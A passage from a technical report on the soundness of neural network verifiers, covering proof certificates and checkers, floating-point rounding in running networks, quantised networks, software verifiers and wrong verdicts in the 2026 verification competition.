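The multipliers don't have to be exact. If the solver had stored 0.499 instead of one half, the x terms would leave 0.002x, and the largest value would be 0.499 + 0.002 − 0.6 = −0.099, which is still negative, so the proof would still be valid. This calculation is the same safe bound as before, with a score of zero.

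The same error matters when the margin is smaller. For the claim that g stays below 0.5001, the largest value would be 0.501 − 0.5001 = 0.0009, and the leaf would fail its check even though the claim is true and better multipliers would prove it.

### Proof production in Marabou

Isac and colleagues added proof production to Marabou in 2022. Simplex only combines equations, so every equation it reaches is a weighted sum of the originals. Marabou records the weights, and when an equation leads to a contradiction, its weights become the proof for that leaf.

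Marabou also tightens the variables' ranges thousands of times during a search, and storing a proof of each change would use too much memory. So it stores two lists of weights per variable, one for the current lower bound and one for the current upper bound, and overwrites them as the bounds improve.

Some bounds come from the ReLUs instead of the equations. For example, if a ReLU's output can't exceed 5, its input can't either. The proof records such a step as a lemma, with a proof of the first bound and the name of the rule that gives the second. The checker accepts only rules from a fixed list.

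The checker's job is much simpler than the verifier's. It confirms that the tree starts from the right problem, that every split covers both cases, and that the lemmas and leaves are valid. It does not need division, which was one source of large errors in the solver.

In tests on 180 ACAS Xu queries, Marabou returned "holds" for 113, and producing proofs added an average of 5.7% to its running time. This probably understates the full slowdown, because several bound-tightening components that the proof mechanism did not yet support were switched off. According to *Marabou 2.0*, proof production still worked with only some of the tool's features in 2024.

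The 113 proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves, of which 77 failed the check. The failures came from 16 queries, mostly a few in each. The solver cvc5 then proved each of the 77 cases impossible in under 20 seconds, so Marabou's verdicts were right for those cases even though its proofs were wrong.

That result also suggests using exact solvers to repair the few leaves where floating-point arithmetic fails. cvc5 is far too slow for the complete problem, but it can handle these leaves because the splits above them have already removed most of the difficulty.

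### Who checks the checker

Marabou's first checker was a C++ program that used floating point, so rounding could affect the check too. Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, argues that a checker should be much simpler than the verifier and demonstrably correct. A mature verifier is a large, complicated library, so proving it correct directly would be nearly infeasible.

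*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) rebuilt the checker in Imandra, a system that can both run code and prove mathematical statements about that same code. Imandra calculates with numbers of any length, so it avoids rounding errors. The 2024 version included a proof of the checker's core but left its full soundness open. The published version, *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2025), completed the proof that if the checker accepts a certificate, the constraints in it have no solution.

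Isac and colleagues point out in *PICID* that the Imandra checker does not support some basic optimisations that verifiers use, which limits it to small networks.

### Making proofs smaller

Marabou saves lemmas as it finds them, before it is clear which ones will be needed. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that works backwards from each leaf and keeps only the lemmas that the leaf's proof uses, directly or through other lemmas.

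They then look for lemmas that a proof uses but doesn't need. Suppose the weighted sum at a leaf is at most −2, and one lemma's tighter bound lowers this limit by 1. With the original, looser bound, the sum is at most −1, which is still negative, so the proof doesn't need the lemma.

The table shows the average effect on four groups of problems. Proof size is the number of leaves and lemmas, each with its own list of multipliers.

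| Problems | Original size | Reduced size | Original checking time | Reduced checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu aircraft networks | 302,021 | 53,145 | 66.4 s | 8.2 s |
| CERSYVE control systems | 163,592 | 51,493 | 13.8 s | 2.8 s |
| CORA image classifier | 49,202 | 11,550 | 1,633 s | 365 s |
| MaxLeaky test network | 55,343 | 34,847 | 2.7 s | 1.9 s |

The reduction slowed verification by 7–20% on most benchmarks but saved a lot of memory. With 16 gigabytes of memory, the original version ran out on 57 of the 180 aircraft queries. Removing only the unused lemmas eliminated these failures and raised the number of "holds" verdicts from 82 to 107.

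In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) propose shrinking the network before producing a proof. Their method removes groups of similar neurons and lets the next layer receive any value that those neurons could have contributed. The certificate contains a proof that the smaller network satisfies the property and a proof that its possible outputs include all those of the original.

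In the small network, for instance, the method could replace the second ReLU with any value from 0 to 1. The maximum of the simplified network is 1, which proves that g stays below 1.1 but not that it stays below 0.8. For the lower threshold, the method would have to restore some detail and try again. It produces a proof only after the simplified network passes, so failed attempts take less work. Elboher and colleagues describe this as work in progress and have not yet measured how much work it saves.

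### Proofs from faster verifiers

The fastest verifiers rely on bound propagation, and detailed proofs of its steps are harder to produce. Duong and Nguyen developed proofs for one such tool, NeuralSAT, which combines branch and bound with logical reasoning about the ReLU cases. Isac and colleagues explain in *PICID* that these proofs are compact because they leave out many details. The checker fills them in by repeatedly calling a mixed-integer solver that uses floating point. This check is independent of NeuralSAT, but it isn't protected against rounding errors.

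PICID connects Marabou to a solver for pure logic and writes every step in Alethe, a standard proof format. Carcara, an existing Alethe checker, then checks the proof using arbitrary-precision arithmetic. Carcara has not been formally proved correct, but its code is much smaller than PICID's.

PICID also uses the proofs to speed up its search. When a case is impossible, the proof shows which splits caused the contradiction. If only two out of ten splits matter, PICID can rule out every other case that contains the same two. On average it solved "holds" queries 2.3 to 5 times faster than the version of Marabou that writes Alethe proofs.

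The researchers compared the tools on the 180 ACAS Xu queries, allowing 90 minutes for each query. The average times cover different sets of solved queries, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Tool | "Holds" verdicts | Mean time to verify | Mean time to check | Proofs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou with Alethe proofs | 82 | 522 s | 395 s | 82 |
| PICID, one core | 95 | 631 s | 503 s | 94 |
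| PICID, 16 cores | 110 | 618 s | 1,014 s | 98 |
| NeuralSAT | 135 | 76 s | 2,816 s | 58 |

NeuralSAT settled the most queries and was by far the fastest, but a smaller share of its verdicts ended with a checked proof. Its checks also took about 37 times as long as verification, because its compact proofs save the verifier work but leave more for the checker. Checking was also slow for PICID on 16 cores, probably because the parallel searches each proved similar facts separately.

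### What the checks caught

Isac and colleagues report that more than 99% of PICID's proofs were valid, counting only those the checker finished. Across all four benchmarks, PICID on 16 cores returned "holds" 598 times, and 527 of these verdicts (88%) had a complete proof that passed. Most of the rest had no proof because PICID settled them in preprocessing, before proof production began. For another 12, the checker ran out of time or memory.

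The problems were concentrated in CERSYVE, a benchmark of small networks that certify the safety of control systems. PICID returned only ten "holds" verdicts there, and four of them lacked a complete valid proof.

Carcara rejected two of those four proofs as invalid. Marabou hadn't settled either query, so it had no verdict to compare. An invalid proof removes the reason to believe the verdict, but the property can still be true, as the 77 leaves in the earlier experiment showed.

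The other two proofs contained holes, which are steps that PICID marks as unproved when its own check of the multipliers fails. Holes are usually harmless, but on one CERSYVE instance PICID wrongly returned "holds" where Marabou returned "violated". The holes in PICID's proof showed which cases it might have wrongly ruled out. Without a proof, a user who ran only PICID would have had no sign that the result might be wrong.

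### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate proves something about the constraints it starts from, so those constraints have to describe the right problem. Marabou and PICID simplify each query before they start recording a proof, and the check would not catch a mistake at that stage. Presolving, which is this kind of simplification, made Cplex miss a solution in the earlier example.

Even a complete certificate applies to the network as defined over the real numbers, and the network that actually runs doesn't use exact arithmetic. Using exact arithmetic in the checker can't remove this mismatch. Cordeiro and colleagues list it among the field's unsolved problems and argue that verifiers should either work on the actual program or show that their guarantees carry over to it.

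## Rounding errors in the network as it runs

Because the running network rounds its results, it can violate a property that a flawless proof establishes for the real-number network. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give an example with SoftSign, a function that some networks use instead of the ReLU:

SoftSign(x) = x / (|x| + 1).

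In exact arithmetic, SoftSign never decreases as x grows. In single precision, the input 15 gives 0.9375, but the slightly larger input 15.000003 gives about 0.93749994. The program computes the denominator by adding 1 to the input, and single-precision numbers just above 16 are twice as far apart as those just below it. For the larger input, the program therefore has to round the denominator, and it rounds up by enough to make the fraction smaller. A correct proof that SoftSign never decreases in exact arithmetic therefore doesn't guarantee that the program's output never decreases.

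### What the output depends on

The choice of algorithm also affects the running network's output, as do precision, hardware and the order of addition. Jia and Rinard ran the first layer of an image classifier with five PyTorch methods for the same calculation, and the rounding errors usually differed. One of the five, Winograd convolution, saves time by rearranging the multiplications as well as the sums, and its errors were larger. Some software also replaces numbers extremely close to zero with zero. Murray found that TensorFlow, another library for running networks, does this in single precision and that users can't turn it off.

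Yao, Su and colleagues (2025) explain in *TAO* that repeated runs of one network can give slightly different outputs even on a single GPU, because the GPU splits a sum among many parallel threads whose timing varies.

These differences seldom change a verdict. Manino and colleagues took 208 properties that verifiers had refuted in the annual competition, translated the networks into C code, and ran the recorded counterexamples. A counterexample still worked for 206 of the properties. They could not check proved properties this way, because a proof comes with no input to run, so they accepted those verdicts untested.

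### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász and colleagues separate two meanings of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its "holds" verdicts are always true of the network computed in exact real arithmetic. It is practically sound if those verdicts are always true of the network as it runs, with the precision, hardware and order of operations of its environment. The researchers prove that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness, even for interval arithmetic with outward rounding.

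Their argument concerns sums, which make up most of a network's work. With outward rounding, a verifier's interval for a sum always contains the exact result, but it may not contain the running network's result:

- If the network adds the same numbers in the same order and precision, its result is inside the interval.
- If the network uses a different order, its result can fall outside the interval.

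The guarantee for a matching order holds because rounding to the nearest number never gives a result below rounding down or above rounding up. So if the network's running total is inside the interval before an addition, it is still inside afterwards.

*On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks* (Szász, 2026) gives an example of a different order of addition, using the numbers 2^53, 1 and 1. Just above 2^53, double precision can represent only even whole numbers.

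| Order of addition | Computed result | Interval with outward rounding |
|---|---|---|
| (2^53 + 1) + 1 | 2^53 | 2^53 to 2^53 + 4 |
| (1 + 1) + 2^53 | 2^53 + 2 | 2^53 + 2 only |

The exact sum is 2^53 + 2. A verifier that adds the two ones first never rounds, so its interval is a single point, and it correctly proves that the sum is greater than 2^53. A network that starts with 2^53 and adds the ones separately loses each 1 to rounding and returns exactly 2^53, which violates the property even though the verifier's arithmetic was correct.

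A mismatch in precision has the same effect. For the sum 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 from the beginning of the report, a double-precision interval contains only 1, but a network that runs in single precision and adds from left to right returns 0.

Trying every order of addition is impractical for a verifier because there are too many. Three numbers can be added in three ways, four in 15 and ten in more than 34 million, and a neuron that reads an MNIST image adds 784. Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness takes far more computation than theoretical soundness. They also tested well-known verifiers on networks designed to behave differently depending on the order or precision of the arithmetic, and all the verifiers gave wrong answers.

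Murray nevertheless lists DeepZ and DeepPoly as sound for a network's floating-point execution. The two accounts are compatible if these tools allow for rounding only in the kind of execution they assume. Szász has since developed two verifiers, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, to handle any order of addition. Szász reports that they correctly bound the networks that the other tools got wrong, but in February 2026 the results were still being prepared for publication.

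### Does a loose bound protect the running network?

A loose bound can absorb rounding in the network as well as in the verifier. Suppose the running network's score is never more than δ above the real-number network's. If the bound U exceeds the true maximum M by at least δ, then a proof that U is below the threshold c also covers the running network, because

M + δ ≤ U < c.

On the small network g(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), the triangle relaxation gives U = 0.75 and the true maximum is 0.5. Any property proved with this bound therefore has a margin of more than 0.25, far larger than any rounding error could be in this network. An exact method would also prove that g stays below 0.5000001, which leaves a margin of only one ten-millionth.

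Jia and Rinard saw this difference when they ran an exact verifier and the bounding verifier CROWN on 32 ordinary images and 32 images very close to the threshold. The exact verifier classified the network as robust on all 64, while CROWN did so on 29 of the ordinary images and none of those close to the threshold.

But the looseness of a bound varies from problem to problem and can disappear. If the small network's inputs run only from 0 to 0.4, neither ReLU can switch, and even interval arithmetic returns the exact maximum of 0.4, which leaves no margin to absorb rounding errors.

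Murray tested whether the Lipschitz margin check is loose enough to cover rounding errors in the running network. The check is loose because its constant usually overstates how fast the winning class's lead can shrink. The certifier was formally verified and calculated in exact fractions, so its own rounding could not affect the results. Murray searched for false certificates, cases where the certifier declared an input safe within some radius but the running network gave a different label to another input within that radius.

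The search found them for all three of the ordinary single-precision networks tested, and Murray stopped at 30 for each. Their radii ranged from about 4 × 10^−8 to 2 × 10^−6. The standard radii for these networks are between 0.141 and 0.3, which is tens of thousands of times larger. The radii of the false certificates followed the precision of the arithmetic:

| Precision | Approximate radii of the false certificates |
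|---|---|
| half (16 bits) | 4 × 10^−4 to 9 × 10^−3 |
| single (32 bits) | 4 × 10^−8 to 2 × 10^−6 |
| double (64 bits) | 10^−16 to 5 × 10^−15 |

At the standard radii, Murray attacked every certified test image in single precision and found no false certificates. A certificate can fail only if the combined rounding errors at the two images exceed the margin by which the check passed plus the amount by which it overstated the change in the lead. In ordinary networks, the errors are too small for this. An attack can miss false certificates, though, so the search doesn't prove that none exist.

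An untrusted source, however, could supply a network altered to enlarge its rounding errors. Murray altered the three networks in this way, lowering the test accuracy of each by less than two percentage points. The certifier's calculation was unaffected, but at the standard radii the attack now refuted 24, 204 and 370 of the networks' certificates for ordinary test images (0.25%, 2.5% and 7.9% of those issued). Looseness usually protects the running network but is not guaranteed to, because a check in real arithmetic never compares the looseness with the rounding error.

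### Adding the rounding error to the check

Verifying slightly more than necessary can allow for rounding only if the margin comes from a proven limit on the rounding error. For example, Jia and Rinard warn that proving robustness for pixel changes of up to 0.1 and claiming it only for changes of up to 0.09999 gives no guarantee, since the effect of rounding may be larger than the margin.

Murray derives such a limit for the Lipschitz check. Finding a Lipschitz constant for the running network would not work, because rounding can make the output jump between neighbouring inputs. For example, (x + 2^24) − 2^24 equals x in exact arithmetic, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. In single precision, it returns 0 for x = 1 and 2 for the next number above 1, so the constant would have to be about 17 million.

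Murray therefore keeps the real-number network's constant and bounds the rounding separately. For an image x, let m_j(x) be the winning class's lead over another class j, as the running network computes it. Let L_j be the Lipschitz constant for that lead in real arithmetic, and ε the radius. The image passes if, for every other class j,

m_j(x) − L_j·ε − E_centre − E_ball > 0.

E_centre limits how far rounding can move the lead at x itself, and E_ball limits how far it can move the lead at any input within the radius. Both are needed because the argument goes from the running network to the real-number network and back:

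1. The running network's lead at x is known. The real-number network's lead there is smaller by at most E_centre.
2. Moving to another input within the radius reduces the real-number lead by at most L_j·ε.
3. The running network's lead at that input is smaller again by at most E_ball.

In the earlier example, the winning class led by 2 and the constant was 5, so the label was safe for any radius below 0.4. If E_centre and E_ball were each 0.05, the limit would fall to 1.9/5 = 0.38.

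To find these two terms, the certifier follows the rounding error through the network. Let D_i be a bound on the total error after layer i, with D_0 = 0 because the input is exact. Then

D_i = α_i·D_{i−1} + β_i.

The factor α_i is slightly more than the most that the layer's weights can stretch a change, and β_i covers the new rounding errors in the layer. For a sum of n products, the new error is at most about

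((1 + u)^n − 1) × (the sum of the products' sizes, ignoring signs),

where u is 2^−24 in single precision and 2^−53 in double. (A further term, usually negligible, covers numbers extremely close to zero.) For 784 products whose sizes add up to 10, this comes to about 0.0005.

This formula is valid for every order of addition, so it avoids the problem that Szász and colleagues found with intervals. For the sum of 2^53, 1 and 1, it allows an error of just over 3, and the largest actual error is 2. The certifier also checks that no number in the calculation can become too large for the format.

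The worst-case limits are often much larger than the real errors. For transformers, Yao and colleagues measured errors 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the worst case on four kinds of GPU. Replacing the limits with typical measurements would make the guarantee statistical, but Murray uses measurements in a way that keeps the proof valid. Before the network goes into use, the certifier runs each image in both single and double precision. The single-precision error at that image is at most the difference between the two results plus a small proven allowance for double-precision errors. The double-precision run also gives the actual size of the neurons' values, which tightens the limit for the rest of the region.

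### What Murray's check costs

Murray compared the check with GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly that runs on a GPU and also allows for rounding in the network. GPUPoly adds a rounding allowance to each product in its analysis, and these allowances build up through wide and deep networks. Murray's check instead subtracts one total for rounding from the lead.

The table gives the percentage of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the tool certifies. Fashion MNIST contains pictures of clothing, EMNIST contains handwritten characters in 62 or 47 classes, and HIGGS contains measurements from particle physics. All the networks run in single precision.

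| Data | Murray, no rounding | Murray, worst-case rounding | Murray, with measurements | GPUPoly, no rounding | GPUPoly, with rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 52.13 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.69 |
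| HIGGS | 62.69 | 59.13 | 61.97 | not tested | not tested |

When it uses measurements, Murray's check loses at most about one percentage point on every network except the CIFAR-10 one, where it loses more than eight. The loss is larger there because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so the numbers entering the network are larger in total and produce more rounding error, and because the radius to certify is smaller. Network size does not explain the difference, since the 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers and the check loses only 0.36 points on it.

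GPUPoly loses most of its certificates on three of the five networks, even though the comparison favours it in two ways. It had to certify a smaller region inside Murray's, and Murray used a modified version of GPUPoly that underestimates the rounding error. The original single-precision mode certified 90.46% on MNIST and at most 0.02% on each of the other four networks. However, all the networks had been trained for Lipschitz certification, which favours Murray's method, so GPUPoly might do better on networks trained for bound propagation.

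Murray's check took 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop processor, and the modified GPUPoly took 92 to 547 milliseconds on a GPU. Murray's certifier also must calculate the layers' constants once for each network, which took 5 to 91 seconds for the image classifiers.

When the network runs in double precision, neither tool loses certificates, but each run takes more time and memory. In half precision, neither tool certifies anything. Murray's theory covers only arithmetic that follows the usual rounding rules, so it does not yet apply to many specialised chips or to operations that a GPU merges into one. Murray proved the theory in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but the tests used a separate Python certifier that has no such proof.

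Constraint solvers can also allow for rounding in the network. According to Murray, the FMIPVerify tool from *Sound Floating-Point Neural Network Verification with MILP* (2024) encloses the floating-point calculation in intervals of real numbers and passes the result to a mixed-integer solver. Its tests used images shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels and networks about a tenth the size of Murray's.

### Verifying the program's code

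The methods so far bound the rounding error. A software verifier can instead model each rounding step exactly. It treats the network as a C program in which every floating-point number is stored in 32 bits and every operation has a fixed rule for computing the bits of its result. A solver then searches for input bits that make the program violate the property. The C code also specifies the order of the operations, which the usual file formats for networks don't specify.

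To test how well this works, Manino and colleagues built NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 problems ranging from single functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. The property being checked holds in 450 problems and fails in 462. They established most of these answers in advance, by building the problem around a known answer or by testing every possible 32-bit input. They gave eight software verifiers 15 minutes of processor time per problem.

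| Tool | Correct | False proofs | False alarms | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 0 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 0 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 0 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 0 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

On average, the tools settled 11% of the problems correctly and 3% wrongly. Almost all the mistakes were false alarms. ESBMC settled the most problems among the tools that made no mistakes. The researchers help to develop ESBMC, but they say they did not change it for this study.

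The tools did best on single layers, where the average tool settled 42% of the problems correctly, compared with less than 10% in every category of complete networks. In the two categories from the neural network competition, which had networks of roughly 64 to 512 neurons, CBMC settled 80 of the 331 problems and the other seven tools settled none.

Calls to standard mathematical functions, such as the exponential, caused many of the false alarms. The C language does not fix how these functions round, so a verifier has to assume a rounding behaviour or be given their code. Supplying the code from one common library removed nearly all of CBMC's and Pinaka's mistakes on such problems, with little effect on the number they got right. It also gave the tools more code to analyse, so ESBMC solved fewer problems.

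Progress has been uneven. An earlier release of the benchmark exposed an error in ESBMC, whose wrong verdicts then fell from 295 to none. The 2025 version settled 231 problems correctly but got ten wrong, and the 2026 version made no mistakes but settled only 114. Modelling every bit gives the most direct guarantee about the running program, as long as the compiler and hardware follow the same rules as the verifier, but it currently works only for networks far smaller than bound propagation can handle.

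### Networks that use whole numbers

Another solution is to change the network so that it has no floating-point errors. Many small devices have processors that work only with integers, so engineers quantise a trained network, replacing its weights and neuron values with integers on a fixed scale. Adding integers gives the same result in any order, as long as no total is too large for the processor to store.

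A quantised network still rounds when it rescales a total, but it does so by a simple rule that constraints can describe exactly. Suppose that the network divides an integer s by 8 and rounds down to get q. Then q is the only whole number for which

8q ≤ s ≤ 8q + 7.

For s = 37, this gives q = 4. Such inequalities fit directly into a mixed-integer program. *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, by Mistry, Saha and Biswas, uses an encoding of this kind that follows the network's arithmetic bit by bit. On most of the paper's benchmarks, this encoding solved significantly more problems than solvers that work on individual bits, and it took about a tenth of the time on the problems that both could solve.

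The user has to verify the quantised network itself, because a proof about the original doesn't apply to it. For example, the small network's score stays below 0.4 for all inputs from −1 to 0.39. If a quantised version first rounds the input to the nearest quarter, it turns 0.39 into 0.5 and returns a score of 0.5.

An exact encoding also doesn't protect against errors in the solver. Neighbouring integers differ by 1, so a tolerance of one millionth is less likely to matter than with real numbers. But the 20-variable problem that many leading solvers failed to solve had only integer variables.

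Jia and Rinard suggest a way to get similar benefits on floating-point hardware. Suppose all the weights and neuron values are multiples of 1/16. Every product is then a multiple of 1/256, and so is every exact sum. If the rounding error in a sum is less than half of 1/256, or about 0.002, the program can recover the exact sum by rounding the result to the nearest multiple of 1/256. The 784-term sum above has an error of at most about 0.0005, so every machine would get the same answer, whatever order it added the terms in.

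Quantising a network to lower precision often reduces its accuracy, and Szász notes that many studies have found considerable losses. Jia and Rinard write that researchers have studied robust training much less for quantised networks than for ordinary ones.

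## What each guarantee costs and how often verdicts are wrong

The annual verification competition offers the broadest comparison of verifiers because the organisers run every tool on the same problems and on machines of equal cost. In 2026 the main track had 3,373 problems in 24 benchmarks, and 13 tools took part. A benchmark is a group of related problems, such as 186 properties of the ACAS Xu aircraft networks. Its proposers set a time limit for each problem, such as 116 seconds for ACAS Xu and 20 seconds for a set of small sentence classifiers.

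Under the rules that Ladner and colleagues describe, a correct verdict earns 10 points and a wrong one costs 150, so one mistake cancels 15 correct verdicts. If a tool guesses "holds" and has a probability p of getting credit, its expected score is

10p − 150(1 − p) = 160p − 150,

so guessing beats the zero points for "unknown" only when p is above 93.75%. But p isn't quite the probability that the property is true, because a false proof usually loses points only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

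### What splitting adds to cheap bounds

Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, entered a deliberately basic tool called SuperSimple. It searches for a counterexample with a standard attack, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and answers "unknown" if neither bound is tight enough to prove the property. It never splits a problem, so its proofs show what one-sided bounds can do by themselves. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses the same bounds but adds branch and bound and other techniques.

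| | SuperSimple | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Properties proved | 544 | 1,982 |
| Violations found | 1,007 | 1,182 |
| Share of all problems settled | 46% | 94% |

SuperSimple found 85% as many violations as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. Finding a counterexample is often easy, and most of the extra work in a complete verifier goes into proofs.

The gap in proofs between α,β-CROWN and SuperSimple overstates the benefit of splitting, partly because the results list SuperSimple on only 16 of the 24 benchmarks. On those 16, α,β-CROWN proved 1,607 properties, about three times as many as SuperSimple.

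Second, the α,β-CROWN team built two of these benchmarks from the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet image collections and removed the images that plain CROWN could verify. SuperSimple proved no properties on the remaining images, while α,β-CROWN proved 266. Excluding these two benchmarks, SuperSimple proved 41% as many properties as α,β-CROWN.

Third, SuperSimple ran on a machine without a GPU. On one problem that both tools proved, SuperSimple took 53.8 seconds and α,β-CROWN took 0.84. The scores therefore don't measure how much computing time a user would save by not splitting.

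The table gives the number of properties each tool proved in some of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | SuperSimple | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Malware classifiers | 120 | 121 |
| CORA image classifiers | 21 | 25 |
| Digit classifier with sheared images | 53 | 64 |
| ACAS Xu aircraft networks | 54 | 139 |
| Sentence classifiers | 161 | 418 |
| Power-grid networks | 17 | 62 |
| Networks for databases and video streaming | 26 | 194 |
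| CERSYVE control systems | 0 | 6 |

Bounds that take little computation were almost enough for the malware classifiers, which have 102,000 to 1.5 million parameters (adjustable settings), but proved nothing for the CERSYVE networks, which have only 1,000 to 4,000. The difference is more likely due to the input region than to network size. A CERSYVE property has to hold for every state of the control system, so the neurons' ranges are wide and the bounds are loose. These networks also have at most six inputs, which makes splitting the region practical.

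A user can therefore start with bounds that take little compute and split only the problems those bounds leave unsolved. For the malware classifiers, one of the 150 problems would have needed splitting.

### Timeouts on networks trained for verification

A complete verifier can run out of time even on networks trained to be easy to verify. Kaulen trained six such image classifiers and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 tasks, 2,994 timed out without a verdict, taking about 832 hours in total.

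A timeout doesn't show whether the network is robust on that image. The last column of the table therefore gives a range, from the share of images proven robust to that share plus the share that timed out.

| Images and largest pixel change | Network | Standard accuracy | Timeouts | Share that could be robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | normal | 83.54% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |
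| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | normal | 57.19% | 1.34% | 35.49–36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 1.32% | 34.60–35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | normal | 41.21% | 2.36% | 27.81–30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 4.01% | 28.35–32.36% |

The ranges overlap in all three pairs, so these results can't show which network in a pair is more robust. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the normal network has nearly six percentage points more certified accuracy, but the wide one could still be more robust. A difference in certified accuracy alone may reflect the verifier as much as the networks.

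Kaulen turned 60 of these tasks into a competition benchmark, deliberately choosing many slow ones. Eighteen of the 60 had timed out in the original runs. With about six minutes per problem, α,β-CROWN settled 38 and the runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 33. SuperSimple found 11 violations, as many as either of those two, but did not prove that any property held.

### How large the networks have become

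In 2017, Reluplex often took hours on the ACAS Xu networks, which have about 13,000 parameters each. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu properties, and α,β-CROWN took about two seconds for many of them. Faster hardware accounts for part of the improvement.

The largest network in the competition, the image classifier VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of the VGG-16 properties, but some of these involve changes to only a single pixel, a far smaller task than verifying changes to all 150,528 input values.

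Smaller networks can be harder to verify. One benchmark contains three traffic-sign classifiers with at most 1.8 million parameters, and most of their weights can only be −1 or 1. No tool proved any of the 45 properties. α,β-CROWN found violations of 36, and the other nine went unsettled. Another benchmark has two transformers with about 70,000 parameters each. Its designers made them shallow and narrow to keep verification feasible, and α,β-CROWN settled 123 of their 200 properties.

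The Lipschitz margin check has scaled to larger networks than any of these. The LipNeXt networks described earlier have one to two billion parameters, and checking an image takes little more computation than running the network. But the check relies on the designers having limited how much each layer can enlarge a change in its input, so it doesn't help verify an ordinary network of that size.

### Wrong verdicts in the competition

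Eight of the 13 tools returned at least one verdict that the organisers counted as wrong. Wrong verdicts include false proofs, counterexamples that failed the organisers' check and missing counterexamples. "Accepted" verdicts are those that earned points.

| Tool | Accepted verdicts | Wrong verdicts | Where the errors occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 254 | 955 | 17 benchmarks |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 | 86 on sentence classifiers, 8 on SoundnessBench |
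| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 | 54 on sentence classifiers, 4 elsewhere |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 | all on SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 | 7 on sheared digits, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 | both on image generators |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 | SoundnessBench |

Little can be inferred about Agate's proofs from its total. None of its counterexamples passed the organisers' check, and its developer reports that a last-minute bug in the code that prepares them made them invalid. The developer has since fixed the bug.

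α,β-CROWN's one error was probably also an invalid counterexample. No tool found a valid counterexample to that property, so the organisers would have had no grounds to mark a "holds" verdict as wrong.

The causes of the other errors are less clear. The networks in SAT ReLU encode logic formulas, so the right answers are known in advance. All 14 of SuperSimple's errors were on formulas with a solution, where the property is false. SuperSimple either "proved" the property anyway or returned an invalid counterexample, and the published results don't show which. Ladner and colleagues give only one cause, Agate's bug, and don't attribute any tool's errors to rounding.

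Mistakes on one easy benchmark can change the ranking. The sentence classifiers have a single hidden layer of 128 neurons, yet NeuralSAT got 86 of the 1,080 problems wrong. If it had answered "unknown" in all 94 cases where it made an error, its total score would have been about 1,866 rather than 1,726, and it would have finished third, ahead of PyRAT.

The remaining five tools, Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, n2v and Bright, had no recorded errors. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. It settled 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner.

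### Why a clean record doesn't prove soundness

SobolBox shows that a tool can have few recorded errors without proving its "holds" verdicts. It samples inputs, searches for the highest and lowest scores near the most promising ones, and answers "holds" if none of the values it finds violates the property. Its developer calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound". The organisers awarded points for 204 of them and recorded only two errors of any kind. For the image generators, SobolBox got credit for nine "holds" verdicts, one more than α,β-CROWN, because nobody found a counterexample to the extra one.

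NNV and n2v can also fall back on statistical methods. The competition's count of "holds" verdicts therefore isn't always a count of proofs.

ACT's result is more doubtful. It returned "holds" for all 200 properties of the two small transformers and got full marks, while the next best tool, α,β-CROWN, verified 123. The benchmark's designers had left out properties for which an attack found a counterexample, so other tools were unlikely to expose a false proof. ACT's answers may be correct, but it proved only one of the 50 true properties on SAT ReLU. In 2023 another tool, Marabou, also reported that it had verified every property in a similar benchmark, and the organisers later found its result unsound.

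### Hidden counterexamples

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, addressed this problem by building networks with known counterexamples that ordinary attacks miss. They started with random inputs and labels, and for half of the inputs chose a nearby point to serve as the counterexample. Training then had two goals:

- The network should give the chosen point the wrong label, but only by a small margin, because a large one would make the point easier to find.
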